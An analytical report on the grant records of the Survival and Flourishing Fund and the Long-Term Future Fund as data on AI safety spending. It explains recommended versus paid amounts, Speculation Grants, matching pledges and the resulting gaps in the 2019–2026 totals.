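# Grant reports of the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund as data on AI safety spending

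## The two funds and the terms they use for money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) are philanthropic funds concerned with humanity's long-term survival. Much of their money has gone to AI safety, meaning research, policy work and training intended to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm. SFF has organised grants since 2019. The LTFF started in 2017 and closed in August 2026. Both have published lists of grants with names and amounts, which people rely on to estimate annual philanthropic spending on AI safety. The lists are harder to use than they look because a grant passes through several stages, and a fund can publish the amount at any of them.

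### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) describes itself as a website that organises donations and publishes recommendations. It does not make grants itself; other people pay the ones it recommends. Most of the money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, whose donations also funded SFF's first grant budget in 2019. Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, joined him in several early rounds, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, joined him in 2026. A copy of SFF's home page stored by the Longterm Wiki in February 2026 gives a total of about $152 million for 2019 through 2025.

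The money moves mainly through donor-advised funds. A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity, which legally owns the assets in it and makes grants on the donor's advice. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has such an account at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and sometimes uses others. A separate company, Survival and Flourishing Corp, pays grants to for-profit businesses. SFF's terms reflect this arrangement. Its evaluators settle on a *recommended amount*, the sum they think a recipient should get, before any legal checks, conditions or payment. Money counts as *paid out* only once it has reached the recipient or a charity acting for the recipient.

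SFF works in *rounds*, cycles of applications, evaluation and announced recommendations that usually take six to eight months. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes how the evaluators, called *Recommenders*, reach their amounts through the *S-Process*, short for "Simulation Process". Each Recommender enters a marginal utility function for an application, a curve showing how much each extra dollar to that applicant is worth. A Recommender might rate the first $50,000 for a small laboratory very highly and the next $50,000 at half as much, because the laboratory could manage without what the second $50,000 would buy. The Recommenders discuss and revise their curves. Meanwhile, the Funder (SFF's word for the person whose money it is) draws similar curves for the Recommenders themselves, to show how far to defer to each one. Software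 combines the two sets of curves into a dollar amount for each applicant, and in 2025 the Funder could still adjust the results. The method favours projects that at least one Recommender is excited about, so an amount on the list is not the group's average opinion.

Half a year is a long wait for a small organisation, so SFF runs a faster channel alongside the rounds. A *Speculation Grant* is an early grant that one of about forty people, called Speculators, can approve from a personal budget before a round ends. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* explains how these grants affect later funding. If the early grant was Y dollars and the round later recommends Z, the recipient gets a further max(0, Z − Y), which is the difference, or nothing if the early grant was larger. An applicant needs a Speculation Grant to be sure of a place in the round, and according to SFF, over 95% of the applications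 that Recommenders evaluated in past rounds had received one. A good part of the money in a new announcement may therefore have been paid months before.

Since 2025, a recommendation can also be partly or wholly a *matching pledge*, which the Funder pays only if the recipient raises money from other donors by a deadline.

SFF can recommend money to an individual, or to a project without charity status, only if the application has a *fiscal sponsor*, which is a charity that receives and holds a grant for somebody else's project. SFF's table of past grants therefore has one column for the organisation and another for the "receiving charity", and the two often differ. For example, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is the receiving charity for the research project AI Impacts. Anyone who sorted the table by receiving charity would credit the institute with the project's money.

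### The Long-Term Future Fund

The LTFF was a more conventional fund, in which a few managers decided how to spend money from large and small donors. It belonged to EA Funds, a group of donation funds connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out where money does the most good. EA Funds' *Get funding for your high-impact project* gives the LTFF's aim as reducing global catastrophic risks, especially those from advanced AI and pandemics.

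The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) specialised in small grants to individuals and new projects. When it began, few other funders were making grants in AI safety, according to its closing announcement, *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. The fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023) reports that its managers funded 263 of 878 applications between March 2022 and March 2023, for about $9.1 million, or some $34,600 a grant. Donors' money went entirely to grantees because the fund raised its running costs separately.

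Asya Bergal chaired the Long-Term Future Fund from February 2021, and under her it replaced its three fixed rounds a year with rolling applications. The managers worked part-time, generally three to ten hours a week, according to Bergal's *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023). By 2023, each application went to one manager, the principal investigator, who weighed its benefits, risks and cost and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average was above a threshold.

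That threshold depended on how much money the fund had. It had ranged from 2.0 to 2.5, but was 2.9 in August 2023, when donations were short. The Long-Term Future Fund evened out its giving over months but generally did not save from one year to the next. A low yearly total may therefore reflect low donations more than a shortage of good projects.

EA Funds told applicants that every grant recommended after a vote still depended on due diligence, the legal and practical checks that a charity makes before it pays out money. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* gives the fullest account of these later steps, though it describes a separate fund for AI risk that has shared managers with the LTFF. At ARM Fund, reviewers with knowledge of charity law examine the approved grant, and the applicant then signs paperwork with an administrator. *Things I often tell people about applying to EA Funds*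 tentatively reports that EA Funds usually transferred money once a month. The checks mattered for the LTFF because grants to individuals, to companies and to work close to politics were among its managers' favourites and also among the hardest to reconcile with charity law.

The LTFF described its grants in *payout reports*. Each report covered a stated period, and the managers often explained their reasons at length. The fund also kept a public database.

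### One grant of $100,000

Suppose three researchers want $100,000 to study how AI systems behave under testing. They have no charity of their own, so they find a fiscal sponsor and apply to SFF in April 2026. In May a Speculator approves $20,000, which reaches the sponsor within about a month. Over the summer the Recommenders enter and revise their curves. In the autumn SFF announces its recommendations and lists $100,000 for the researchers, with a note of the $20,000 Speculation Grant.

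SFF's published figure dates from this point, when the sponsor has $20,000 and the other $80,000 has not been transferred. For a charity grant, SFF usually estimates about 20 business days from approval to payment, and the donor-advised fund's own checks can add one to three months. If the process goes well, the $80,000 arrives before Christmas, but it may never arrive. SFF warned in its 2025 announcement that some recommendations might not become grants if the Funder finds them too difficult or slow to complete.

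SFF's two published totals would differ if the early grant were larger than the round's recommendation. If the Speculator had approved $120,000, the researchers would keep all of it, although the round recommended only $100,000. SFF's total for "funding recommended" would include $100,000 for them. Its larger total, a forecast of the money *expected to be distributed*, would include $120,000, because it covers the recommendations plus any Speculation Grant money already given above them.

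Suppose instead that $40,000 of the $100,000 was a matching pledge of one dollar for each dollar raised. The list would still show a recommendation of $100,000. To collect the last $40,000, the researchers would have to raise $40,000 elsewhere and send proof of the donations after a quarter ends. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) then verifies the donations before the Funder pays, under the rules in its *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*. If the researchers raised nothing, they would receive $60,000.

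If the same project had asked the LTFF for $100,000 in stipends in 2023, the request would have been about three times the fund's average grant but well below the $500,000 that EA Funds gives as its upper limit. If the principal investigator scored it 3.5 and a second manager scored it 2.5, the average of 3.0 would clear the threshold of 2.9. The checks, the paperwork and the transfer would follow, in that order.

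The stage at which the $100,000 enters the public record depends on the year. In its April 2019 report, the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) listed its grants before the Centre for Effective Altruism, then responsible for the checks, had finished them. The opening lines describe the grants as only recommendations, but the sum at the foot of the list is labelled "Total distributed", so a reader who saw only that line would take it for money paid. *April 2023*, the payout report for January 2022 to April 2023 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), is clearer because it gives separate totals for money recommended and money paid out. However, its itemised list includes a large stipend for the alignment researcher Alexander Turner that the fund had approved but not yet paid, so adding up the lines does not give the amount paid. The list also leaves out 52 grantees from that period who asked the fund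 not to report on them publicly. If our three researchers had done the same, a search of the list would not find them.

### What estimators want from the records

The two funds' grant records are unusually useful because they are public, cover many years and give the amount for each recipient. An estimator who disagrees with someone else's total can therefore recount from the individual entries. SFF's table goes back to 2019 and shows the round, the source of the money, the recipient, the receiving charity and the stated purpose of each grant.

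The records cover gifts but not what recipients did with them. SFF generally does not follow a grantee's activity after a grant. Its table also does not show everything its Funders give, because they can make grants that the S-Process did not endorse.

Adding the two funds' totals together can also count money twice because of *regrants*, which are grants to a body that gives the money away again. SFF recommended grants to the LTFF in both of its 2021 rounds, and those dollars can appear in both SFF's table and the LTFF's reports. The overlap is larger with Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is the largest funder in the field. Bergal and colleagues put its share of the LTFF's funding in 2022 at about 45%, so adding the LTFF's grants to Coefficient Giving's counts a lot of money twice.

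How well the figures measure AI safety spending depends partly on how much of the published money was paid. Refusals at the legal stage probably account for little of the difference between published and paid amounts. ARM Fund reports that almost all of its approved applications pass the legal checks, and Coefficient Giving, which also approves first and pays later, says that over 99.5% of its conditionally approved grants have been paid. Neither rate comes from SFF or the LTFF, but nothing suggests that their lawyers were far stricter. Conditions and delays seem to be the bigger problem. SFF expected to pay the grants from its smaller 2026 rounds, on climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement, as late as March 2027, so anyone who dates grants by the name of the round will put money paid in 2027 in the wrong year.

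To estimate how much of the money was for AI safety, a reader has to sort the grants by cause, and reasonable people will sort some of them differently. SFF's table has no column for cause, and the stated purpose is very often just "general support". Its 2026 grantees include METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, but also the Institute for Family Studies and a foundation for research on longevity. The LTFF's April 2019 list includes grants for a biosecurity summit and for giving copies of a Harry Potter fan novel to winners of mathematics olympiads.

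Totals from different years may not be comparable. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* gives totals for funding "distributed" up to the first round of 2023, and for funding "expected to be distributed" from the second round of that year. The new wording does not by itself show that SFF changed what it counted. Bergal did change the LTFF's reporting practice. She stopped requiring detailed payout reports and let grantees opt out of public reporting, which she defended as a worthwhile tradeoff for making more good grants. The LTFF's reporting periods also changed. Its April 2023 report covers sixteen months, and the headline totals do not separate 2022 from the first four months of 2023.

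## SFF round announcements: what a total contains

SFF announces one total at the end of each round, and that total is the easiest figure to copy into an estimate of yearly spending. The table below gives it for every round since late 2019, next to the range SFF had published in advance. Most of these figures come from SFF's page of past announcements. As a check, the last column gives the sum of each round's entries in SFF's grant table as of 16 November 2026.

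| Round | Advance estimate | Announced total | Sum of the lines in the grant table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019-Q4 | $1M–$2M | $2.01M | $0.92M |
| 2020-H1 | $0.8M–$1.5M | $1.82M | $1.82M |
| 2020-H2 | $2.5M–$3M | $3.625M | $3.605M |
| 2021-H1 | $9M–$10M | $9.756M | $9.756M |
| 2021-H2 | $8M–$12M | $9.609M | $9.609M |
| 2022-H1 | $5M–$10M | $8.063M | $8.723M |
| 2022-H2 | $8M | $10M | $9.50M |
| 2023-H1 | $10M | $21M | $20.08M |
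| 2023-H2 | $9M–$21M | $21.29M | $11.16M |
| 2024, main round | $5M–$15M | $19.86M | $19.86M |
| 2024, flexHEGs round | $1M–$4M | $4.1M | $4.10M |
| 2025 | $10M–$20M | $34.92M | $34.33M |
| 2026, Main Round | $14M–$28M | $63.64M | $63.1M |

Q4 is the fourth quarter of a year, and H1 and H2 are its first and second halves. The flexHEGs round funded work on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", proposed safety mechanisms that would be built into AI chips.

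Ten of the thirteen totals were above SFF's advance estimate, though the 2019-Q4 total was only $10,000 above, and none were below it. The 2025 total was 75% above the top of its estimated range, and the 2026 total was more than double the top of its range. Using SFF's advance range to fill in a missing round will therefore probably understate its total.

The grants listed in the table for 2019-Q4 add up to less than half of the announced total. All of them came from SFF's own donor-advised fund, so the other $1.09 million probably came from donors whose grants SFF never added to the table. The table also lists six grants from 2019-Q3, worth $880,000, but the announcements page gives no total for that quarter.

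### From "distributed" to "expected to be distributed"

SFF described its totals as "distributed" through the first round of 2023, but they probably count recommended grants rather than completed payments. In 2020-H1, 2021-H1 and 2021-H2, the announced total equals the sum of the recommendations in the grant table, to the thousand dollars in the two 2021 rounds. SFF pays grants over several months, so a count of payments made by the close of a round would be unlikely to match the full list of recommendations.

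The announced total for the 2020-H2 round also seems to include conditional money. The round's grants include $295,000 for the Topos Institute, a research group, with the stated purpose "Conditional Support". Without that money, the listed grants add up to about $315,000 less than the announced total. Unless the institute had already met the conditions, SFF was counting money as distributed that it might never pay.

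The later phrase, "expected to be distributed", therefore seems to describe much the same count more accurately. When SFF adopted this wording, it also began to explain what the total included. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) divided the $21.29 million for 2023-H2 into $9.16 million recommended by its own S-Process, $9.62 million recommended by a separate programme called Lightspeed Grants, and $2.51 million already given above the recommendations. SFF included the Lightspeed grants because Tallinn, the largest Funder of both programmes, asked it to.

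A plot of the totals would show the two rounds of 2023 as almost identical, at $21 million and $21.29 million, even though the amount that SFF's own Recommenders put forward fell by more than half. Part of that fall was deliberate, because Lightspeed settled its amounts first and SFF's Recommenders took them into account to avoid over-funding people who had applied to both. Most of the Lightspeed money is also missing from SFF's grant table, so the grants listed there for the second round add up to only $11.16 million.

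The 2023-H2 announcement has a separate column for each source of money. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, was a Funder alongside Tallinn in that round. SFF's grant table has named funders from the start, but its layout has changed. In 2020-H1, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours has three separate lines, for $120,000 from SFF's donor-advised fund, $30,000 from Tallinn and $30,000 from McCaleb. In 2026, a recipient with two funders has one line with both amounts in a single cell, such as "$4,000 and $26,000" for a mathematics conference. Counting only the first amount in each cell would greatly understate the total.

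The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) separates the $19.01 million recommended from the $19.86 million expected, and reports how much had already reached recipients. Speculation Grants had delivered $3.99 million of the recommended money and another $0.85 million above it. The remaining $15.02 million had not yet been delivered, so recipients had about a quarter of the $19.86 million at the time of the announcement.

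The same announcement introduced a breakdown by *track*, or panel of Recommenders. The Main Track had six people. The Freedom Track, concerned with preventing concentrations of authority, had three, as did the Fairness Track, concerned with using AI to help people who have little power. SFF also added a simulated evaluator, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, which averages all the real Recommenders' curves with equal weight. Of the amounts recommended in 2024, $11.78 million came from the Main Track, $3.29 million from the Freedom Track, $2.26 million from the Fairness Track and $1.69 million from the simulated evaluator.

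The freedom and fairness totals show which Recommenders picked the recipients, but are little help in working out what the recipients do. In 2025, the three Freedom Track Recommenders put forward $13.99 million, while applications that targeted freedom alone received $1.11 million. The figures differ because every Recommender could evaluate every eligible application. Recommenders crossed the track boundaries so often that year that SFF called the distinctions "less meaningful" and published a second breakdown, by the track that applicants had chosen. For example, $1,561,000 of the $1,607,000 recommended for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, came from the Freedom Track.

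### The parts of the 2025 total

The 2025 announcement has the most detailed breakdown by payment status. The Survival and Flourishing Fund divided the money like this:

| Status when SFF announced the round | Amount |
|---|---|
| Recommended, payment pending | $18.42M |
| Recommended as a matching pledge | $8.83M |
| Recommended, already paid as a Speculation Grant | $6.15M |
| Recommended as a matching pledge, earlier awarded as a Speculation Grant | $0.88M |
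| Recommended, earlier awarded as a Speculation Grant, payment pending | $0.05M |
| Total recommended | $34.33M |
| Speculation Grants above the recommendations, already paid | $0.59M |
| Total expected to be distributed | $34.92M |

On that day recipients had $6.74 million, or 19% of the headline total. Another $18.47 million still had to go through checks and transfers. The remaining $9.71 million, or 28%, depended on recipients raising money from other people. If they had raised nothing and every other grant had gone through, the round would have delivered $25.21 million.

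In the cases behind the $0.88 million, the Speculation Grant was itself a promise to match donations, whereas such a grant is normally money that arrives early. MIRI is probably the clearest example. The 2025 announcement lists a matching pledge of $1,392,000 for it and a Speculation Grant of $215,000. The later grant table marks the whole $1,607,000 as a pledge, so MIRI's entire recommendation appears to have been conditional. Palisade Research and Lightcone Infrastructure also have larger pledges in the later table than in the announcement, by $195,000 and $150,000 respectively. Together the three recipients account for $560,000 of the $880,000.

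The pledges also make the recommended amounts for 2025 a little harder to compare with those for 2024. The S-Process software gave a boost to applicants who agreed to take some of their money as a pledge, crediting them with the outside donations that the pledge would require. The boost presumably made some recommendations larger, but SFF does not report by how much.

The recommendations on SFF's list add up to the full $34.33 million, so a reader can trace all of it to named recipients, even though SFF describes the list as containing "most" of the final recommendations.

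### When the early grant is larger than the recommendation

The difference between $34.33 million and $34.92 million comes from the rule for Speculation Grants. SFF deducts an early grant Y from the recommendation Z and takes nothing back if Y is larger, so each recipient should end up with max(Y, Z), the larger of the two. Adding this up over all recipients gives

expected total = sum of all Z + sum of all max(0, Y − Z).

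The first sum is the recommended total, and the second is the excess.

The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, had received a Speculation Grant of $433,911 before the 2025 round ended. The Recommenders then settled on $289,000. The center keeps the $433,911 and gets nothing more. SFF counts $289,000 of this as recommended money it had already paid, and the other $144,911 as excess.

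SFF recommended $2,035,000 for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop. Of this, $95,000 was an early Speculation Grant, $1,440,000 was further funding with no matching condition, and $500,000 was a pledge to match outside donations dollar for dollar until 30 June 2026. Depending on its fundraising, the project could therefore expect between $1,535,000 and $2,035,000. SFF's total includes the higher figure.

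Seven recipients accounted for the entire $0.59 million of excess in 2025. The largest gap was at the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute, which had a Speculation Grant of $235,000 and a recommendation of $85,000. The 2024 excess of $0.85 million was even more concentrated, with more than half coming from a laboratory at the Australian National University that had an early grant of $480,000 and a recommendation of $32,000. In such cases a Speculator seems to have rated a project more highly than the Recommenders did some months later, although the Recommenders may also have known that the project no longer needed the money.

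In 2023-H2 SFF treated one of Tallinn's own gifts the same way. He had given $1 million to Max Tegmark's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology before the round ended, and the round recommended $223,000 for the group. The gift replaced the recommendation, and the $777,000 difference went into the excess.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) does not apply this rule consistently in its grant table. For 2024 the table lists the larger of the two amounts, so the Australian laboratory appears with $480,000. For 2023-H2 and 2025 it lists the recommendation, so the group at MIT appears with $223,000 and the Center for AI Safety with $289,000. As a result, the lines for 2024 add up to the expected total and the lines for 2025 add up to the recommended one. The inconsistency is less than 2% of the round for 2025, but it is more serious for 2023-H2, where a training programme for alignment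 researchers appears with $345,000 although SFF meant to give it the $885,000 that a Speculator had approved.

### What can change after publication

SFF warns that some recommendations may never become grants and that others may appear later, once it has confirmed the details. Fiscal sponsors and stated purposes can also change as applicants send in updates.

A May 2025 archived copy of the 2024 round announcement lists 80 recipients, with recommendations totaling $19.01 million. In November 2026 the grant table listed the same 80 recipients, but their amounts totaled $19.86 million. The $850,000 difference arose because SFF had replaced seven recommendations with the recipients' larger Speculation Grants, so it does not show that the round grew. The other 73 amounts were identical.

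The 2025 list has been just as stable. Its entries still added up to $34.33 million in November 2026, though some descriptions had changed. A $100,000 grant for the Open Memetics Institute is now listed under the name Epistemic Garden, with the same receiving charity. A grant to a group at the University of Toronto is now split equally with the University of Michigan.

An unchanged line in the table is weak evidence that money arrived, though all 80 recipients in 2024 may have received theirs. SFF calls the table a list of grants that it has recommended, so a recommendation that fell through would presumably stay on it. SFF also does not seem to revise the table to record payments. The Center for AI Safety's line for 2025 still shows $289,000, although the center was due to receive a different sum under SFF's own rule.

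Earlier rounds appear to have changed, since their listed grants no longer add up to the announced totals. The grants listed for 2022-H1 come to $660,000 more than SFF announced. That list runs from largest to smallest except for six small grants at the end, worth $183,000 in total, which look like later additions. Nothing obvious explains the other $477,000. The grants listed for 2023-H1 come to about $0.9 million less than the announced $21 million. Rounding could account for at most $0.5 million of that. The rest may be grants that SFF dropped, or Speculation Grants that it counted in the total but left out of the table.

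Some of the money may be invested rather than given. Under its 2026 rules, the Survival and Flourishing Fund decides case by case whether to support a company with a grant, which takes no share of ownership, or with an investment. An investment could return a profit, so it isn't philanthropic spending in the ordinary sense. The 2026 table includes $315,000 for Apollo Research, which studies AI systems that deceive their developers, and $338,000 for Ulyssean, which makes security tools. Both are public benefit corporations, a type of for-profit company. The table doesn't show whether they received grants or investments.

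Hypothetical amounts published after a round are easy to add to its total by mistake. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists what organisations would have received if the budget had been $5 million or $15 million larger. The Survival and Flourishing Fund calculated these amounts by rerunning its software with the larger budgets, and published them to attract other donors. The round's $34.92 million total includes none of this hypothetical money. METR, for example, was recommended $548,000 and would have received a further $1,210,000 if the budget had been $15 million larger. Adding the two would give more than three times the amount actually recommended.

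SFF's round totals leave out some of the funding it arranges. In 2024 SFF set up an Initiative Committee, which makes grants without waiting for applications. The committee's grants appear in the same table as the others but aren't counted in any round's total. One of its 2024 grants, $4 million to the Montreal AI institute Mila, was more than twice the size of any grant in that year's main round. Survival and Flourishing Corp is also offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million, separate from the 2026 round, for setting up inspections between leading AI companies. Tallinn has promised at least $5 million toward the prize.

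### The 2026 results

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million across four rounds in 2026, according to its *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*. The Main Round was to receive $14 million to $28 million of this, with $10 million to $20 million for the Main Track and $2 million to $4 million each for the Freedom and Fairness Tracks. Three smaller theme rounds were to receive $2 million to $4 million each.

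The Main Round alone came to $63.64 million. SFF named Tallinn as its only Funder when it invited applications, but Moskovitz had joined him by the time it announced the results. The grants listed in the table add up to about $63.1 million, with some $34.1 million from Tallinn and $29.0 million from Moskovitz. The remaining half million is probably excess Speculation Grants, as in 2025.

Tallinn's share was almost exactly the $34.33 million that the 2025 round recommended from his money. Nearly all of the growth in the announced totals came from a second donor, so the totals alone give the false impression that SFF's main source of funds nearly doubled its giving in a year. Tallinn's share alone was still about $6 million above the top of the estimate.

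About $9.0 million of Tallinn's money is in matching pledges, and the table marks none of Moskovitz's that way. The conditional share of the round is therefore about 14%, half the 2025 share. The share varies by organization. METR has the largest pledge, $1,426,000 of its $2,201,000 recommendation, so almost two-thirds of the recommendation depends on other donors. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong, has the largest recommendation, $3,682,000, of which only $493,000 is a pledge.

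As of 16 November 2026, SFF had not published results for the three theme rounds, which it had promised by the end of that month. The only available figure is the combined estimate of $6 million to $12 million. SFF's record with such estimates suggests that the total will be near the top of that range or above it, but that record may not apply here because these rounds are new, have their own Recommenders, and were planned with Tallinn as the only Funder.

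## Matching pledges in SFF's 2025 round

The least certain part of the 2025 total is the $9.71 million that recipients could collect only by raising money from other donors. The last fundraising deadline passed on 30 September 2026, but SFF's public figures don't show whether each recipient met its terms fully, partly or not at all. In November 2026 the grant table on SFF's home page still listed the pledges at full value, so the main evidence is the recipients' own fundraising pages.

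### How a pledge works

Applicants chose the terms. Under the rules of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, each one named a matching rate, a target for outside donations, a deadline at the end of a quarter, and a baseline sum that it wanted without conditions. The rate is the number of dollars the Funder adds for each outside dollar, and it could run from 0.25x to 4x. An organisation with a pledge of P dollars at rate r that raises D dollars receives

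matching payment = min(P, r × D),

so it has to raise P / r to collect the whole pledge.

The baseline sum determines how much of a recommendation becomes conditional. SFF gives the example of an applicant with a baseline of $35,000 and a maximum pledge of $100,000. If the round recommends $20,000, all of it is an ordinary grant. If the round recommends $100,000, the first $35,000 is an ordinary grant and the other $65,000 is a conditional pledge. If the round recommends $250,000, the pledge is capped at $100,000 and the other $150,000 is an ordinary grant.

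To set the boost for applicants who accept a pledge, SFF's software first calculates what each applicant would get without matching and how much the Recommenders value that sum. It then calculates the value of that sum plus the outside donations the pledge is expected to bring in, allowing for the share of the pledge that the applicant will probably claim. The second value divided by the first is the "leverage multiplier". Suppose a grant to a laboratory is worth 10 points by itself and 16 points with the expected outside money. The multiplier is 1.6, so the software scales up the Recommenders' curves for that laboratory by 60% before it calculates the final amounts. Lower rates produce a larger boost, because a pledge at 0.25x calls for four outside dollars for every dollar from the Funder.

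The outside money has to reach the organisation after SFF announces the pledge and before the deadline, and it can't come from SFF or the round's Funder, even indirectly. A large foundation's money counts as much as a small donor's, and money counts even if the donor promised it before the pledge existed or never heard of the pledge. An organisation already expecting a big grant could therefore choose 0.25x, take the largest boost and collect its match without finding any new donors. Applicants can exclude a regular supporter from the match, but they don't have to. If the software counts money that was coming anyway as a result of the pledge, it overstates the pledge's effect.

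Recipients claim the matching money quarterly, and each payment must be at least $10,000. Modeling Cooperation, which builds software for AI governance researchers, therefore told its donors that it had to raise at least $10,000 to receive any of its $26,000 match. Under a strict reading of the rule, an organisation that raises $9,000 at 1x in one quarter and $9,000 in the next would receive no matching money.

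### The 29 pledges

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 announcement lists 29 matching pledges worth $8.83 million. To collect the full amount, recipients needed about $15.4 million in outside money (the sum of each pledge divided by its matching rate). Recipients chose a rate of 1x for 22 of the 29 pledges, and none chose 4x.

The lower the matching rate, the more an organization had to raise from other donors to collect each dollar of its pledge. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) had a pledge of $696,000 at 0.25x, so it needed $2,784,000 from other donors to collect the full amount. MIRI had $1,392,000 at 1x and needed to raise the same amount. The Flourishing Future Foundation had $270,000 at 3x and needed only $90,000, which would have brought GovAI $22,500 in matching funds.

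Four organisations chose a matching rate of 0.25x: GovAI, the research group FAR AI, Lightcone Infrastructure and the Effective Institutions Project. They account for 26% of the pledged money but 59% of the outside donations required. An estimate that assumes one outside dollar for each pledged dollar would understate the amount recipients had to raise by about $6.6 million.

Some recipients depended on their pledges far more than others. For twelve of the 29, the pledge and the Speculation Grant together make up the entire recommendation, so the round gave them no new unconditional money. These twelve account for $6.11 million of the $8.83 million. GovAI, for example, was recommended $756,000, of which $60,000 was its Speculation Grant and the rest was a pledge. The RAND Corporation's pledge was $22,000, only about 2% of its $1,022,000 recommendation.

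The value of the pledges was spread fairly evenly across the deadlines. Pledges worth $1.88 million expired on 31 December 2025, $2.00 million on 31 March 2026, $2.40 million on 30 June and $2.55 million on 30 September.

The 29 listed pledges leave out $0.88 million of Speculation Grants that were also promises to match donations. Recipients had to raise donations to receive this money too, as their fundraising pages confirm. Palisade Research's *Help us research catastrophic AI risks and tell the world* (2025) offered donors a match of up to $1,133,000, which is the listed pledge of $928,000 plus the whole Speculation Grant of $205,000. SFF's own table lists $1,123,000 of this as a pledge and $10,000 as an ordinary grant. Including the matching Speculation Grants for MIRI, Palisade and Lightcone brings the outside money required to about $16.4 million. The remaining $320,000 or so of the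 $0.88 million can't be traced to named recipients.

### Which recipients met their pledges

The seven largest pledges make up 65% of the listed total. The table gives the outcome for each, and for AI Safety Camp, a training programme whose pledge was much smaller but whose progress is partly public.

| Recipient | Listed pledge | Outside donations needed | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
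| MIRI | $1,392,000 | $1,392,000 | 31 Dec 2025 | Met, by MIRI's account |
| PIBBSS | $994,000 | $994,000 | 30 June 2026 | Unknown |
| Palisade Research | $928,000 | $928,000 | 31 March 2026 | Unknown |
| FAR AI | $719,000 | $2,876,000 | 30 Sept 2026 | Probably met |
| GovAI | $696,000 | $2,784,000 | 30 Sept 2026 | Unknown |
| AI Futures Project | $500,000 | $500,000 | 30 June 2026 | Unknown |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $500,000 | $2,000,000 | 31 March 2026 | Probably met in part |
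| AI Safety Camp | $110,000 | $110,000 | 31 March 2026 | At least partly met |

PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, is a research organisation.

The evidence is best for MIRI. After its December fundraiser closed, MIRI (2025) added a note to the campaign page that it had raised just over $1.8 million and secured all the available matching funds. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $1,802,437 from donors and rounds the match to $1.6 million. It also gives a combined total of $3,409,437, which implies a match of $1,607,000. That is the full amount SFF recommended for MIRI, so the early $215,000 was conditional too.

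MIRI had only $514,853 before 25 December, and $582,427 came on the last day of the year. The final count also includes cheques, employer matches and other gifts that arrived in early 2026 but that MIRI's accountants could assign to December, whereas SFF counts only money that arrived by the deadline. MIRI's first count in January was "just over 1.6M", about the sum it needed, and eligible gifts from before the December campaign could have covered a small gap. SFF may therefore have paid slightly less than $1,607,000, but a large shortfall is unlikely. MIRI writes in one passage that it received the match and in another that the match "will bring" the total up, so its statements do not fully confirm that SFF had paid.

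The deadline also made much larger sums ineligible for matching. An anonymous donor offered MIRI $2.9 million in January 2026, and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million shortly afterwards.

FAR AI didn't need a public campaign to qualify for the match. It secured over $30 million in funding commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), with Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences among the main supporters. For the match, less than a tenth of that had to arrive between SFF's announcement and the end of September 2026. Some of the committed money may not have arrived in time, some may have arrived too early to count, and the $30 million includes SFF's own support. Even so, FAR AI very likely collected the matching money. It is just as unlikely that a 25-cent match caused many of those commitments, and some of the same dollars will appear in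 the other funders' records.

Lightcone's case is more confusing because the matching rate it gave donors is half of SFF's. In its fundraising post for 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure said SFF would match donations of up to $2.6 million at 12.5%, for a maximum of $325,000. SFF's grant table lists a pledge of $650,000, which at SFF's rate of 0.25x would also require $2.6 million in donations. A full claim might therefore be worth either $325,000 or $650,000. A June 2026 copy of Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* shows $1,457,155 raised. If all of that came from eligible donors by 31 March, the match would have been about $182,000 at Lightcone's rate or $364,000 at SFF's. Donations by other routes would raise these amounts, and late ones would lower them.

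By May 2026, Palisade Research's donation page showed $52,667 against a target of more than $1.1 million. That figure is a minimum for donations made through the page, and it is almost useless for estimating the total raised. An organisation of Palisade's size usually gets most of its money from a few large donors, who have little reason to use a web form.

AI Safety Camp was still inviting donations shortly before its March deadline, with up to $50,000 of its $110,000 match remaining. It had therefore raised about $60,000 that it expected SFF to match. It asked donors to email a receipt and agree to let SFF contact them, since a gift counts only if SFF can verify it. A separate donation page showed $20,000 raised, a third of what the other appeal implies, so that page alone badly understated its progress.

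PIBBSS, GovAI and the AI Futures Project don't appear to have published anything that shows whether they raised their matching funds. This is weak evidence that they fell short, since organisations have no reason to advertise a shortfall. But they would also have had no campaign to report on if they raised the money from existing funders.

### What the 2025 round paid

Without any matching payments, the total is $25.21 million. Adding MIRI's $1.61 million and AI Safety Camp's first $60,000 raises the lower bound to about $26.9 million. This assumes that SFF verified both sets of donations and that the Funder completed the $18.47 million of ordinary grants still pending at the announcement. Each 1% of those grants that fell through would lower the bound by about $185,000, so they are a small source of uncertainty compared with the pledges.

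The upper bound is the announced $34.92 million, reached only if every recipient met every pledge in full. If Lightcone was right that its match could not exceed $325,000, the upper bound falls to $34.6 million.

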